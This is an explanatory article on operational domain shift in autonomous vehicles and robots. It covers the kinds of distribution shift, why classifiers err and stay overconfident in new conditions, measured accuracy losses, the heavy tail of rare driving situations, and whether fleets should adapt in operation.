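# Operational domain shift in autonomous systems: why retraining the fleet does not easily remove misclassification, and whether systems should adapt in operation

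## What is operational domain shift, and why is it a problem for fleets?

Operational domain shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained and tested an autonomous system and the conditions in which it has to work. It affects self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots because they all rely on models that learn from examples, and any set of examples comes from particular places, seasons and sensors. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes how his team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently not trained it in rain or in construction zones, where people wear yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. A model trained only on such fair-weather data can end up labelling anything yellow as a road sign.

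Ansys, an engineering software company, described what seems to be the same finding in a 2020 magazine article on Koopman's company. A detector that had correctly picked out pedestrians along a city street missed a worker at a construction site because its training data contained no neon yellow vests. Similar failures can have other causes, so a missed person in a bright vest is not proof of a gap in the training data. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reported that the automatic braking systems of two production cars, a Honda and a Mazda, struggled in tests with pedestrians wearing reflective strips. The institute thought the moving strips had probably confused the sensors, but it could not say why.

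### The basic terms

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to one of a set of classes, such as pedestrian, cyclist or road sign. A domain is the set of conditions that inputs come from, including the place, the weather, the sensors and the surrounding objects. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution p(x, y) over inputs x and correct labels y, so it determines how often each kind of input occurs and its correct label. The development domain is the one represented in the data that developers use to train and test the system before release. The operational domain is the one the system operates in after release.

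Most machine learning relies on the assumption that these two distributions are the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption, and domain shift occurs when it fails. Autonomous systems are unusually exposed to domain shift, almost by definition. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) lists operation in complex and unpredictable environments as one of the characteristics of autonomy. In that usage, a robot in an assembly plant is automated rather than autonomous, however sophisticated it is, because the plant's engineers control everything it will encounter.

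A fleet is a large number of deployed systems that run the same software. If the classifier in one car cannot recognise a person in a yellow vest, the classifiers in the rest of the fleet cannot either.

### Outside the declared conditions, or new within them

Developers usually declare an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they designed a system to work. The standard automotive definition, which Leahy and colleagues quote, covers environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city, at any hour, in any weather short of snow. The European aviation regulator, EASA, has adapted the term for machine-learning components in aircraft (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*).

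Such a declaration always leaves out some detail of the real world. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats the ODD as the part of a larger operational domain that satisfies a written specification. The specification may omit some attributes, which further assumptions then have to cover. Few specifications are likely to mention the colour of pedestrians' coats, for example. Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) likewise find that the description is often incomplete for complex systems, even though certification in many fields requires such a description.

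A system can therefore meet unfamiliar conditions both outside and inside its ODD. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector. A Chinese road sign lies outside the ODD of a car developed for the European market, so the developer never claimed that the car could read it. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD and is covered by the developer's claim, but the model may not have learned it if only a few training images show it. Hodge and colleagues add that the fault can also lie in how the developers ran the training, if they chose the settings that gave the best overall score and the resulting model happens to fail on one particular sign.

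Shifts outside the ODD and shifts within it need different remedies. The developer's safety guarantees don't apply outside the ODD, so the sensible course is to detect the boundary and keep the vehicle within it. This is hard because owners move vehicles about; Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and then imported to Britain. When a shift occurs within the ODD, the weather, street and time of day are all as declared, so a monitor that checks only those conditions will raise no alarm. Dario and colleagues, who work on detecting runways in images taken during landing, therefore propose separate monitors for violations of the ODD, for unfamiliar inputs within it, and for inputs that the model is likely to get wrong, whether or not they are familiar. They need the last of these because unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to error, as a model sometimes copes with an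 input unlike anything in its training data and sometimes fails on one that closely resembles that data.

The yellow clothing could be inside or outside the ODD. If a developer had restricted the ODD to dry weather, a raincoat in a downpour would be outside it, while a high-visibility vest on a dry day would be inside it, provided the ODD included the city's roadworks. The classifier would make the same mistake in both cases, but only the mistake with the vest would contradict something the developer had claimed. Both are edge cases under Koopman's definition, which covers anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world.

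### Three kinds of shift

The distribution p(x, y) factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

Here p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y) how often each class occurs. The term p(y | x) gives the probability of each class for a given input, and p(x | y) describes what the members of a class look like. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) uses these factors to distinguish the ways a domain can change.

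In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, developers train a car's vision model on daytime images, and the car then drives at night. Pedestrians look different in the dark, but the correct label for them is the same. Fog, a blurred lens or a loose camera can also cause covariate shift. The yellow raincoat is another example, because the correct label was still "person".

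In a label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while p(x | y) stays the same. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country where there are more pedestrians. Although pedestrians look the same as before, the shift can cause errors because a classifier relies partly on how common each class is when an image is ambiguous. Suppose that a dim upright shape is twice as likely to appear when the object is a post as when it is a person. Where people make up a tenth of these objects, the chance that the shape is a person is about 5 per cent. Where they make up half, it is 33 per cent. A classifier that still uses the old frequencies will greatly underestimate the chance that the shape is a person, and so will be too likely to classify it as a post.

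In a concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, which means that p(y | x) itself changes. Koopman contrasts a stop sign on a fixed pole with one on a pole held by a construction worker. At the fixed sign, a car stops and then goes on when the way is clear. At the hand-held sign, it must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". If a classifier receives only a cropped picture of the sign's face, the two inputs are identical but require different answers. Sinha and colleagues trace abrupt changes of this sort to important features that the model does not observe, and here the missing feature is the pole. If the model received the whole scene, the problem would look more like a covariate shift, because everything needed for the right answer would be visible, but in a combination that the training data lacked.

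These terms are not used consistently. Hodge and colleagues, for example, also use "label shift" when an entirely new class appears. Real changes of domain also tend to combine several kinds of shift. A car shipped from the United States to Britain would probably encounter every kind within a week.

### Misclassification and later errors

Hodge and colleagues describe four stages in an autonomous system: sensors capture data, perception components turn the data into objects and concepts, planning components predict what will happen and choose an action, and controllers carry it out. Misclassification is a failure of the perception stage. A system can also perceive a scene correctly and then predict or decide badly, as happened in several of the best-documented robotaxi failures.

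On 23 March 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's report to the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car perceived both sections of the bus when the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. As the bus slowed, the software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and pulling the rear along with it, so the car braked too late. The car had recognised the bus correctly but wrongly predicted its movement.

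Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had a comparable failure at the stage after detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that on 20 April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car came upon an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. According to the recall documents, as quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the car "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when it detects a lane that may be flooded. The car detected the flooding at least well enough to slow down, but it responded wrongly.

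The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in another Waymo case, a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less authoritative source, adds that the officer had waved the car to a stop, and that it rolled forward into a collision once the officer was out of sight. If that is right, the car recognized the signal correctly but stopped acting on it.

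A better classifier would probably have prevented none of these crashes, so they are not evidence that new domains cause misclassification. It is not always possible to tell whether a failure came from misclassification or from a poor decision. In June 2026, NHTSA acknowledged a recall of 3,871 Waymo systems whose software may let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone (NHTSA, 2026). That description alone fits both a failure to recognise a barrier and a poor decision about a recognised one. Some robots also have no separate perception stage, such as the household robot arms that Sinha and colleagues discuss, in which a single network turns camera images directly into movements.

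The recalls do show how a fault spreads across a fleet. Cruise recalled 300 systems after one collision, and all of them had the defect. After the flood in April, regulators put the defect rate among 3,791 Waymo vehicles at 100 per cent, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. By November, the figure for Waymo's whole fleet was 4,488, according to AutoSpies. As a fleet grows, its cars will drive more miles in more cities and meet more conditions that the training data lacked.

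### The argument for adapting in operation

A group at the University of Bristol and the defence and electronics company Thales drew a radical conclusion from this situation. Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *DIRA*, argue that classifiers should go on learning after deployment. Their reasoning, with one step filled in from a later paper by two of the same researchers, runs as follows:

1. Classifiers may misclassify inputs when they meet domains that developers did not identify during development.
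2. Developers cannot identify all such domains in advance.
3. Taking systems out of operation to retrain them becomes impractical as their number grows.
4. Classifiers should therefore be able to adapt during operation, using only a few samples from the new domain (2 to 100, say).

The claim about foresight is only implicit in the 2022 paper, but Ghobrial and Eder (2023) state outright in *DIRA-SS* that there are too many possible environments to capture during development. They also reject the obvious workaround of defining the operating environment so strictly that nothing unforeseen can happen in it, because they think a system confined like that would no longer serve the purpose for which people want autonomy.

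The number of samples is small because a system can gather only a few on the spot. A network retrained on a handful of new images tends to lose what it could do before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual way to prevent this is to add the new images to the original training set and retrain on all of it, which is cumbersome on a working vehicle. DIRA is a method that avoids that step. Ghobrial and colleagues divide adaptation into detecting that the domain has changed, obtaining correct labels for the new samples, and retraining. DIRA deals only with the retraining, and it assumes that the classes stay the same while the inputs change, so of the shifts described above, it mainly addresses covariate shift.

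The three premises are all empirical, but some are easier to test than others. Anyone with a classifier and labelled data from a second domain can measure whether errors increase. It is harder to establish whether developers can foresee every domain, because the answer depends on how finely one divides conditions into domains, and most of the evidence comes from surprises that have already happened. The claim about withdrawal concerns logistics and cost, so it could hold for some fleets but not others, and could change as software delivery changes.

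Ghobrial and Eder's remark about the purpose of autonomy is a value judgement, and the conclusion is a recommendation. To reach it from the premises, one must also assume that retraining requires taking systems out of operation, and that a classifier that has altered itself on the road is safe enough to leave there. Ghobrial and colleagues accept that a system's safety may need reassessment after it adapts, but they leave that question outside the scope of their paper.

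## Why does a classifier make more mistakes in a new domain?

The Bristol and Thales argument starts from the premise that classifiers make more mistakes in domains their developers did not prepare for. The main reason is how a classifier learns. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its answers on the development data match the correct labels as closely as possible. This produces a decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible inputs where the model's answer switches from one class to another. The development data determines the boundary's position only near the examples. Elsewhere, many boundaries would fit the data equally well, and which one the model learns depends on the network's design and on chance details of training, such as the order of the examples.

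Training also favours any feature that predicts the label in the development data, even if it has nothing to do with the object itself. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a household robot arm that identifies objects partly by their backgrounds. Pans usually appear in kitchens in its training images, so it may fail to recognise a pan on a sofa. Tests on new images from the same domain won't reveal this reliance on backgrounds, because the backgrounds predict the label there too.

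### A worked example: fog

Suppose a classifier decides whether an upright shape is a pedestrian from a single number, the shape's contrast with its background. In clear air, the readings follow a normal distribution with mean 2 for pedestrians and mean 0 for other shapes, such as posts and shadows. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and pedestrians and other shapes are equally common. The classifier makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold of 1, halfway between the means. This threshold is one standard deviation from each mean, so the classifier misses 16 per cent of pedestrians and raises a false alarm on 16 per cent of other shapes.

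Fog then lowers every reading by 1. Pedestrians now average 1, which is the threshold, so the classifier misses half of them. Other shapes average −1, two standard deviations below the threshold, so false alarms fall to about 2 per cent. The average error rises from 16 to about 26 per cent, but the share of pedestrians missed, which is the more dangerous kind of error, triples.

The two groups are as far apart as before, so this fog has destroyed no information, and moving the threshold to 0 would bring the error back to 16 per cent. All the extra mistakes come from the boundary now being in the wrong place. Real fog would probably also push the two groups closer together, and no change to the boundary could remove the extra mistakes that causes.

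### Why the model can be confident and wrong

Classifiers usually attach a probability to each answer. In the example, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a shape with reading x is a pedestrian as 2x − 2 in clear air. A model that has learned this rule outputs an 88 per cent probability that a shape with a reading of 0 is not a pedestrian, which is correct in clear air. In the fog, the correct log-odds are 2x, so a shape with the same reading is equally likely to be a pedestrian or something else. The model still outputs 88 per cent because its probabilities reflect how often each reading occurred with each class in the development data.

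A model's confidence can also grow as inputs move further from the development data. A reading of 10 would give the model more than 99.9999 per cent confidence that it had found a pedestrian, although hardly any pedestrian in those data had a reading above 5. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of neural network almost always behaves like this. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each. An input that moves ever further in one direction eventually stays in a single region, where the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to the distance. The network's final step, the softmax function, turns a wide gap into near certainty.

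The theorem shows that a network's confidence does not necessarily fall as its inputs become less like its training data. It does not explain every confident mistake on a foggy street, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far a camera image can move in any direction.

### A bound on the error in the new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result on how much worse a classifier can get. It applies to classifiers that choose between two classes. With "dev" for the development domain and "op" for the operational domain, it reads:

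error_op(h) ≤ error_dev(h) + ½ d(dev, op) + λ

Here h is the trained classifier, one of a set H of classifiers that the training method could have produced. The terms error_dev(h) and error_op(h) are the probabilities that h gives the wrong answer in each domain.

The divergence d measures how much the development and operational domains differ with respect to the classifiers in H. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other at some rate in each domain. The term ½ d is the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs in H.

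The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest total error any single classifier in H can achieve when its errors in the two domains are added together.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. In the operational domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. They disagree there at a rate at most ½ d higher than in the development domain. In the development domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

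In the fog example, let H contain every possible threshold. The development error is 16 per cent. Two thresholds disagree about the readings between them, so ½ d is the largest difference between the domains in the share of readings within any one interval. That interval is everything above 0.5, which contains 62 per cent of readings in clear air and 38 per cent in fog, so ½ d is 24 per cent. The best joint classifier has its threshold at 0.5 and an error of about 19 per cent in each domain, so λ, the sum of the two errors, is 38 per cent. Adding the three terms gives an upper bound of 78 per cent on the error in fog. The actual error is 26 per cent, and tossing a coin would give 50 per cent.

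The bound gives only an upper limit on the error in the new domain. A large divergence does not mean that the error will rise much, since the inputs may have changed in ways that don't matter to the classifier in use. A small divergence is reassuring only if λ is also small. Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images, but they cannot estimate λ without correct labels from the new domain. Suppose that the stop signs in the earlier example are all fixed in development and all hand-held in operation. The cropped images are identical, so the divergence is zero. But every correct answer has changed, so a classifier that is always right in one domain is always wrong in the other, and λ is 1.

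The bound is also of little numerical use for large networks. When developers estimate the divergence from samples, Ben-David and colleagues add a term for sampling error. This term grows with the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is. With a VC dimension of one million and a million images from each domain, the term alone exceeds 20, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Developers therefore have to measure how much accuracy a particular classifier loses in a new domain.

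### Measured losses from weather, noise and cameras

The classic way to measure the loss is to damage test images artificially. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog, snow and similar corruptions at graded strengths to photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for image classification. More recent work checks such synthetic damage against physical changes. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet pictures that had been rephotographed from a screen under 54 conditions and from paper prints under 162. They grouped the conditions by the models' average accuracy, which fell as low as 40 per cent even in the mild group and was below 20 per cent in the extreme group.

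Synthetic corruption was a useful but incomplete guide to which images a model would misclassify under physical corruption. For each model, Wei and colleagues selected the fifth of the images that looked riskiest under synthetic corruption. On average, these included 67 per cent of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45 per cent under mild print recapture, compared with about 20 per cent for a random fifth. Selecting images by the model's confidence on the clean version was less effective, finding 58 and 36 per cent of the failures.

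In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) severely corrupted the camera images that driving models use to plan a path. For one model, UniAD, the share of planned paths that would have led to a collision rose from 0.29 per cent on clean images to 0.95 per cent with heavy noise and 0.97 per cent with snow, but only to 0.32 per cent with fog. The same fog raised the rate for an older model, ST-P3, from 1.61 to 5.38 per cent. So the damage depends as much on which features a model uses as on the weather. These figures come from recorded drives, in which the model's plans did not steer the car, so they leave out errors that build up after a car's first mistake.

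### Measured losses in new cities

In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained perception models on scenes from Singapore and tested them in Boston. On object detection, the Singapore-trained model scored 10.2 out of 100, while a model trained on both cities scored 16.5. On labelling the ground around the car, they scored 43 and 76. Some of this gap comes from the amount of training data rather than domain shift, because the two-city model had more than twice as much.

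Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, controlled for this much better. They found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark made from recorded drives in four cities, lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They divided the data again so that the training and test areas barely overlapped, trained new copies of each model on a training set of almost the same size, and compared the old and new copies on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen. The three models that used cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they had not trained on the area. A model with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For two of the three models with sensors, the share of scenes that scored zero roughly doubled, in one case from 5.4 to 10.6 per cent.

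The models gained the extra points by memorising places. For DiffusionDrive, the model with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. The models trained on the original data also drew correct road layouts for areas no camera could see. As with the pan in the kitchen, location predicted the right answer in the development data, so the models used it.

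A driving score mixes perception with planning, but Poh and colleagues also measured how well the models labelled each patch of ground, which is a classification task. DiffusionDrive's score for walkways, where 1 is a perfect match with the true map, fell from 0.49 to 0.21 in areas it had not trained on, and its score for roads fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Part of the drop occurs because the model can remember ground hidden from view only in areas it trained on, but its score for roads in plain view still fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

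Two models trained without any data from Pittsburgh lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Löwens and colleagues had earlier left out Pittsburgh too and found no loss. But they used a different model, and many of their test scenes were computer reconstructions seen from positions off the recorded route, so both results may be right.

Planning can fail in a new city even when perception is perfect. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a driving policy on Boston traffic and ran it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The policy reached its goal in only 42 per cent of scenarios. The simulator supplied the positions of roads and nearby vehicles directly, so misclassification could not have caused the failures.

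### Does broad pretraining make shift unimportant?

Most of these models were trained on data from a few cities. Many current vision models are instead first pretrained on an enormous variety of images, and one could argue that very little is still new to them. If so, domain shift would be a problem caused by small datasets, and it would already be fading as the field moves to larger ones.

The best evidence for this view comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Constant Eye*. They used an image generator to redraw 2,304 real driving scenes in ten styles, such as heavy snow, dusk and motion blur, while keeping the road and every object in place. Any drop in driving score must therefore come almost entirely from the change in appearance. They tested three planners in three versions: the standard one, one with some of the redrawn styles added to its training data, and one that took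 its visual features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model whose parameters they left unchanged ("frozen"). The table shows how much each version's driving score fell on styles that none of the versions had seen in training.

| Planner | Standard | Trained on other styles | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 10.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 7.9% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| GTRS-Dense | 5.8% | 3.1% | 0.7% |

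Broad pretraining removed most of the loss without meaningfully lowering scores on the original images. But the benefit depended on keeping the pretrained parameters frozen. With a smaller version of DINOv3, the loss was 2.2 per cent when they were frozen and 7.5 per cent when training adjusted them to the driving data. The adjusted model did slightly better on a standard test, so a developer who looked only at that test would have chosen the model with the larger loss.

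The redrawn scenes contain no new objects or road layouts, and the evidence about those is weaker. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, built 100 pairs of simulated routes, with one difference within each pair, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8 per cent lower on the altered routes than on the familiar ones. SimLingo, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, fell from 79 to 55 per cent. Orion, which also includes a large language model, had the smallest relative fall, but it started at only 52 per cent. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data completed 95 per cent of the altered routes, so the task was possible.

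In one scenario, a wall with a life-size picture of a road blocked the way. SimLingo correctly identified a car in the picture but planned a path into it. The model had evidently learned from pretraining what roads and cars look like, but this did not prevent the error. Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that their results carry over directly to real roads. Some of the failures were also in planning, as the performance of one model that received the true positions of all objects still fell from 85 to 58 per cent.

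Companies report much better results from real streets. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), by the British self-driving company Wayve, describes taking one model through 90 cities on three continents without retraining it. By 2026 the total had passed 500 cities, according to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor. These results suggest that a new city does not always make a classifier fail. However, Wayve already had some data from all but about 13 (14 per cent) of the first 90 cities. Human supervisors were in charge throughout, and the company did not report how often they intervened. When Wayve first moved from Britain to the United States, it needed 500 hours of American driving data to approach its British performance, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues read Wayve's record as showing that a large model transfers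 to cities that resemble its training data, but that cities with distinctly different traffic still require new data.

If that is right, variety in the training data should matter more than quantity. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) supports this for a related task, identifying complex traffic situations in a dataset from other cities. A model trained on 63,000 scenarios from varied places did better than one trained on 200,000 from a single area.

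Waymo faces the most demanding test because its cars have no driver on board. Its driving model includes a component trained with Google's Gemini to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo had driven over 270 million autonomous miles by the end of June 2026 and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury as a result. In addition to this broad training, Waymo compares the system's driving in each new city with an established baseline and refines the model where local conditions call for it, according to its *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). The company says these local differences are "becoming fewer with every city". Its safety record therefore reflects both broad training and local checking. Waymo can do this checking because it knows when it is entering a new city, but it cannot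 prepare in the same way for a new domain that appears without warning on a street its cars already use.

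## Why can developers not find every domain before deployment?

Errors in new domains would matter less if developers could use testing to find the conditions that cause them, then train for those conditions. Ghobrial and Eder think developers cannot, because there are too many possible environments. But most of these environments may differ in ways that do not affect the classifier, so their number alone does not show that developers will miss the dangerous cases. That depends more on whether those cases fall into a few kinds that recur often or many kinds that each occur very rarely.

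### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compared two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average, so its developer sees about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles of testing.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of surprise, all equally common. Each kind occurs once per 100 million miles, so it appears about ten times in a billion miles of testing. The chance that testing misses at least one of the 100 kinds is about half a per cent. If every fix works, the developer has almost certainly removed all the surprises.

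Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals only about 1 per cent of them. The developer fixes those 1,000 or so faults, but the other 99,000 kinds still occur at a combined rate of 0.99 per million miles, so the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

Halving the rate would take about 69 billion miles of testing. In March 2026 Waymo said its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, and at that pace the testing would take more than 300 years.

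A distribution has a heavy tail when very rare kinds together make up a large share of the total. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* that a heavy tail causes trouble even if the world has not changed. Even when the training data and the road follow the same distribution, a finite sample will still miss most of the tail.

The rarity of some events also limits adaptation in operation. A method that needs between 2 and 100 samples could help with fog that lasts all afternoon, but it could do little about a surprise that occurs once per 100 billion miles, because the event would end before the car had a second sample.

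### Estimating what testing has missed

A developer does not know in advance how many kinds of surprise exist, but can get a rough idea from the test log of how many testing has missed. It has probably missed many if most kinds in the log appear only once, and few if most appear several times.

Good–Turing estimation turns this into a number. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the problem while trying to break German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. With n observations, of which f₁ belong to kinds seen exactly once, the estimate is:

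probability that the next observation is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose that a test fleet logs 20 surprises. Eight involve double-parked vans, five involve cyclists riding against the traffic, three involve fallen branches, and each of the other four is unlike anything else in the log. The estimated chance that the next surprise will be a new kind is 4/20, or about 20 per cent. If one entry were removed at random, there would be a 4 in 20 chance that none of the remaining 19 was of the same kind. The next surprise is in nearly the same position, except that it is compared with 20 entries instead of 19.

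In Koopman's case with 100 kinds, hardly any kind appears only once, so the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 99 per cent. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) sets out a version of the method that counts only the items of interest, and this version also works per mile. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives 0.99 unseen surprises per million miles, the rate that remained after the fixes.

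The estimate is quite accurate for large samples. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), its mean squared error with n observations is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the distribution. The typical error is therefore at most about 18 percentage points with 20 observations and 2.5 points with 1,000.

These guarantees assume that the observations are independent and that future driving resembles past driving, so an estimate from Phoenix is of little use in Boston. The estimate also depends on what the engineers count as one kind. If they file a double-parked van in rain separately from one in sunshine, more kinds will appear only once in the data, and the estimate will rise. Pal and colleagues found that this effect was large in data from wearable motion sensors. When they divided 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they got 78 distinct states.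 When they divided the data more finely, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They got a similar figure from hospital records but did not test driving data.

### Familiar things in new combinations

The number of kinds is large partly because ordinary things can combine in so many ways. Koopman observes that any respectable training set will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs. The fixed and hand-held stop signs described earlier can both involve all three, since a pedestrian may be resting a hand on the fixed sign's pole. A model can have seen thousands of examples of each object without learning that the correct response depends on whether the pole is fixed to the ground.

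Other details, such as a high-visibility vest or nearby roadworks, help to tell the two scenes apart, but the roadworks may be around a corner. Schools add further variations. A stop sign on the side of a school bus is an instruction only when it is extended. A pupil may also have a stop sign printed on a backpack.

Developers cannot find every domain before deployment because features combine in too many ways, and many combinations are rare. Twenty features that can each be present or absent give about a million combinations. If three independent features each appear in one scene in 100, all three appear together in one scene in a million. Real features often occur together, however, which makes some combinations much more common. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that roadworks can bring together unusual objects, lane layouts that contradict the car's map, and workers directing traffic by hand. A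 developer who knows this can study roadworks as a group, without waiting to meet every combination separately.

### The curse of rarity

A model may not learn from a rare case even after developers find it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, distinguish the curse of rarity from the well-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of features. The curse of rarity is that almost all the available data contain very little information about safety-critical events.

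At each training step, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the parameters would affect performance on each example, then averages the results. Liu and Feng consider a case in which ordinary examples contribute only random noise to this average. If one example in a million is safety-critical, the variance of an average over all the data is at least a million times that of an average that counts only the critical examples. This assumes that the ordinary examples' contributions are typically as large as those of the critical examples, which Liu and Feng consider most plausible early in training.

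To train on the critical examples alone, someone must first identify them. Liu and Feng argue that crashes are not enough, because a model also needs to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing.

### Why larger fleets meet more surprises

If surprises occur once per million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week meets about four a week. A fleet ten times as large meets about 40, or nearly six a day, with equally good software and the same risk per mile for each passenger. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn more quirks into problems.

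The rate per mile may also rise when a fleet enters a new city, because some rare cases are local. Koopman lists chairs that residents leave in the street to reserve parking spaces, and students who run across a busy road from their bus just before classes start. But a larger fleet collects examples faster, so its developer can fix the more common kinds sooner.

Developers could have foreseen some of the situations that their systems failed to handle. A Waymo car in the San Francisco Bay Area could not cope with a road closure caused by a grass fire, and a police officer had to get in and move it. Koopman points out that grass fires are entirely predictable in California and that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, has mentioned wildfires since its first edition in 2020. Treating every failure on the road as unforeseeable therefore overstates how much developers could not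 have known.

### Looking for rare cases without waiting for them

Simulation is the most common reply to the heavy-tail argument. A developer can simulate a thousand grass fires without driving anywhere, and can vary the smoke, the traffic and the position of the police car. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) uses simulated hard cases, such as night driving, heavy rain and rare combinations of events, to train models for real roads. *Dash2Sim* builds its simulations from ordinary dashcam videos, so they are based on real events.

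Developers still have to decide what to simulate. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, argue that a simulator can replace road testing for rare events but cannot reveal which rare events matter. Fixing faults until the car passes every simulated test removes only the faults those tests can detect. A 2023 review, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found that no automated method of generating scenarios covered the real world completely. Generative models have improved greatly since then, and Koopman expects them to help with some unusual combinations, though probably not enough.

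Human drivers are a better source of situations that nobody anticipated. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, according to Liu and Feng, so they cover in about eight days the 69 billion miles that would take Waymo's fleet centuries. Tesla already collects useful events from its customers' cars, partly by running its driving software in the background while a person drives. Collecting data this way seems to be the strongest practical answer to Koopman's calculation, although only cars with suitable sensors and software can contribute.

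In recordings on that scale, it is difficult to find the few seconds that matter. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset of difficult driving scenes, an automated search of Waymo's recordings kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1 per cent of the total. Human reviewers then rejected about 70 per cent of what the search had found. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes another search, in which a language model lists the elements of each scene and a score measures how rare each element is. This score should be good at finding a horse on a motorway, but it would be less likely to find the hand-held stop sign, because the person, the pole and the sign are each common.

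### How much of the tail must developers cover?

Under ISO 21448, developers do not need to find every rare case if the ones they miss cause little enough harm. This international standard covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design is inadequate. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), it requires developers to evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is sufficiently low. Risk depends on severity as well as frequency, so many harmless unknown scenarios may be acceptable.

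Koopman agrees that the aim was never to catch every case, but objects that the remaining risk may still be too high. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if the unknown hazards have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of them might be too expensive.

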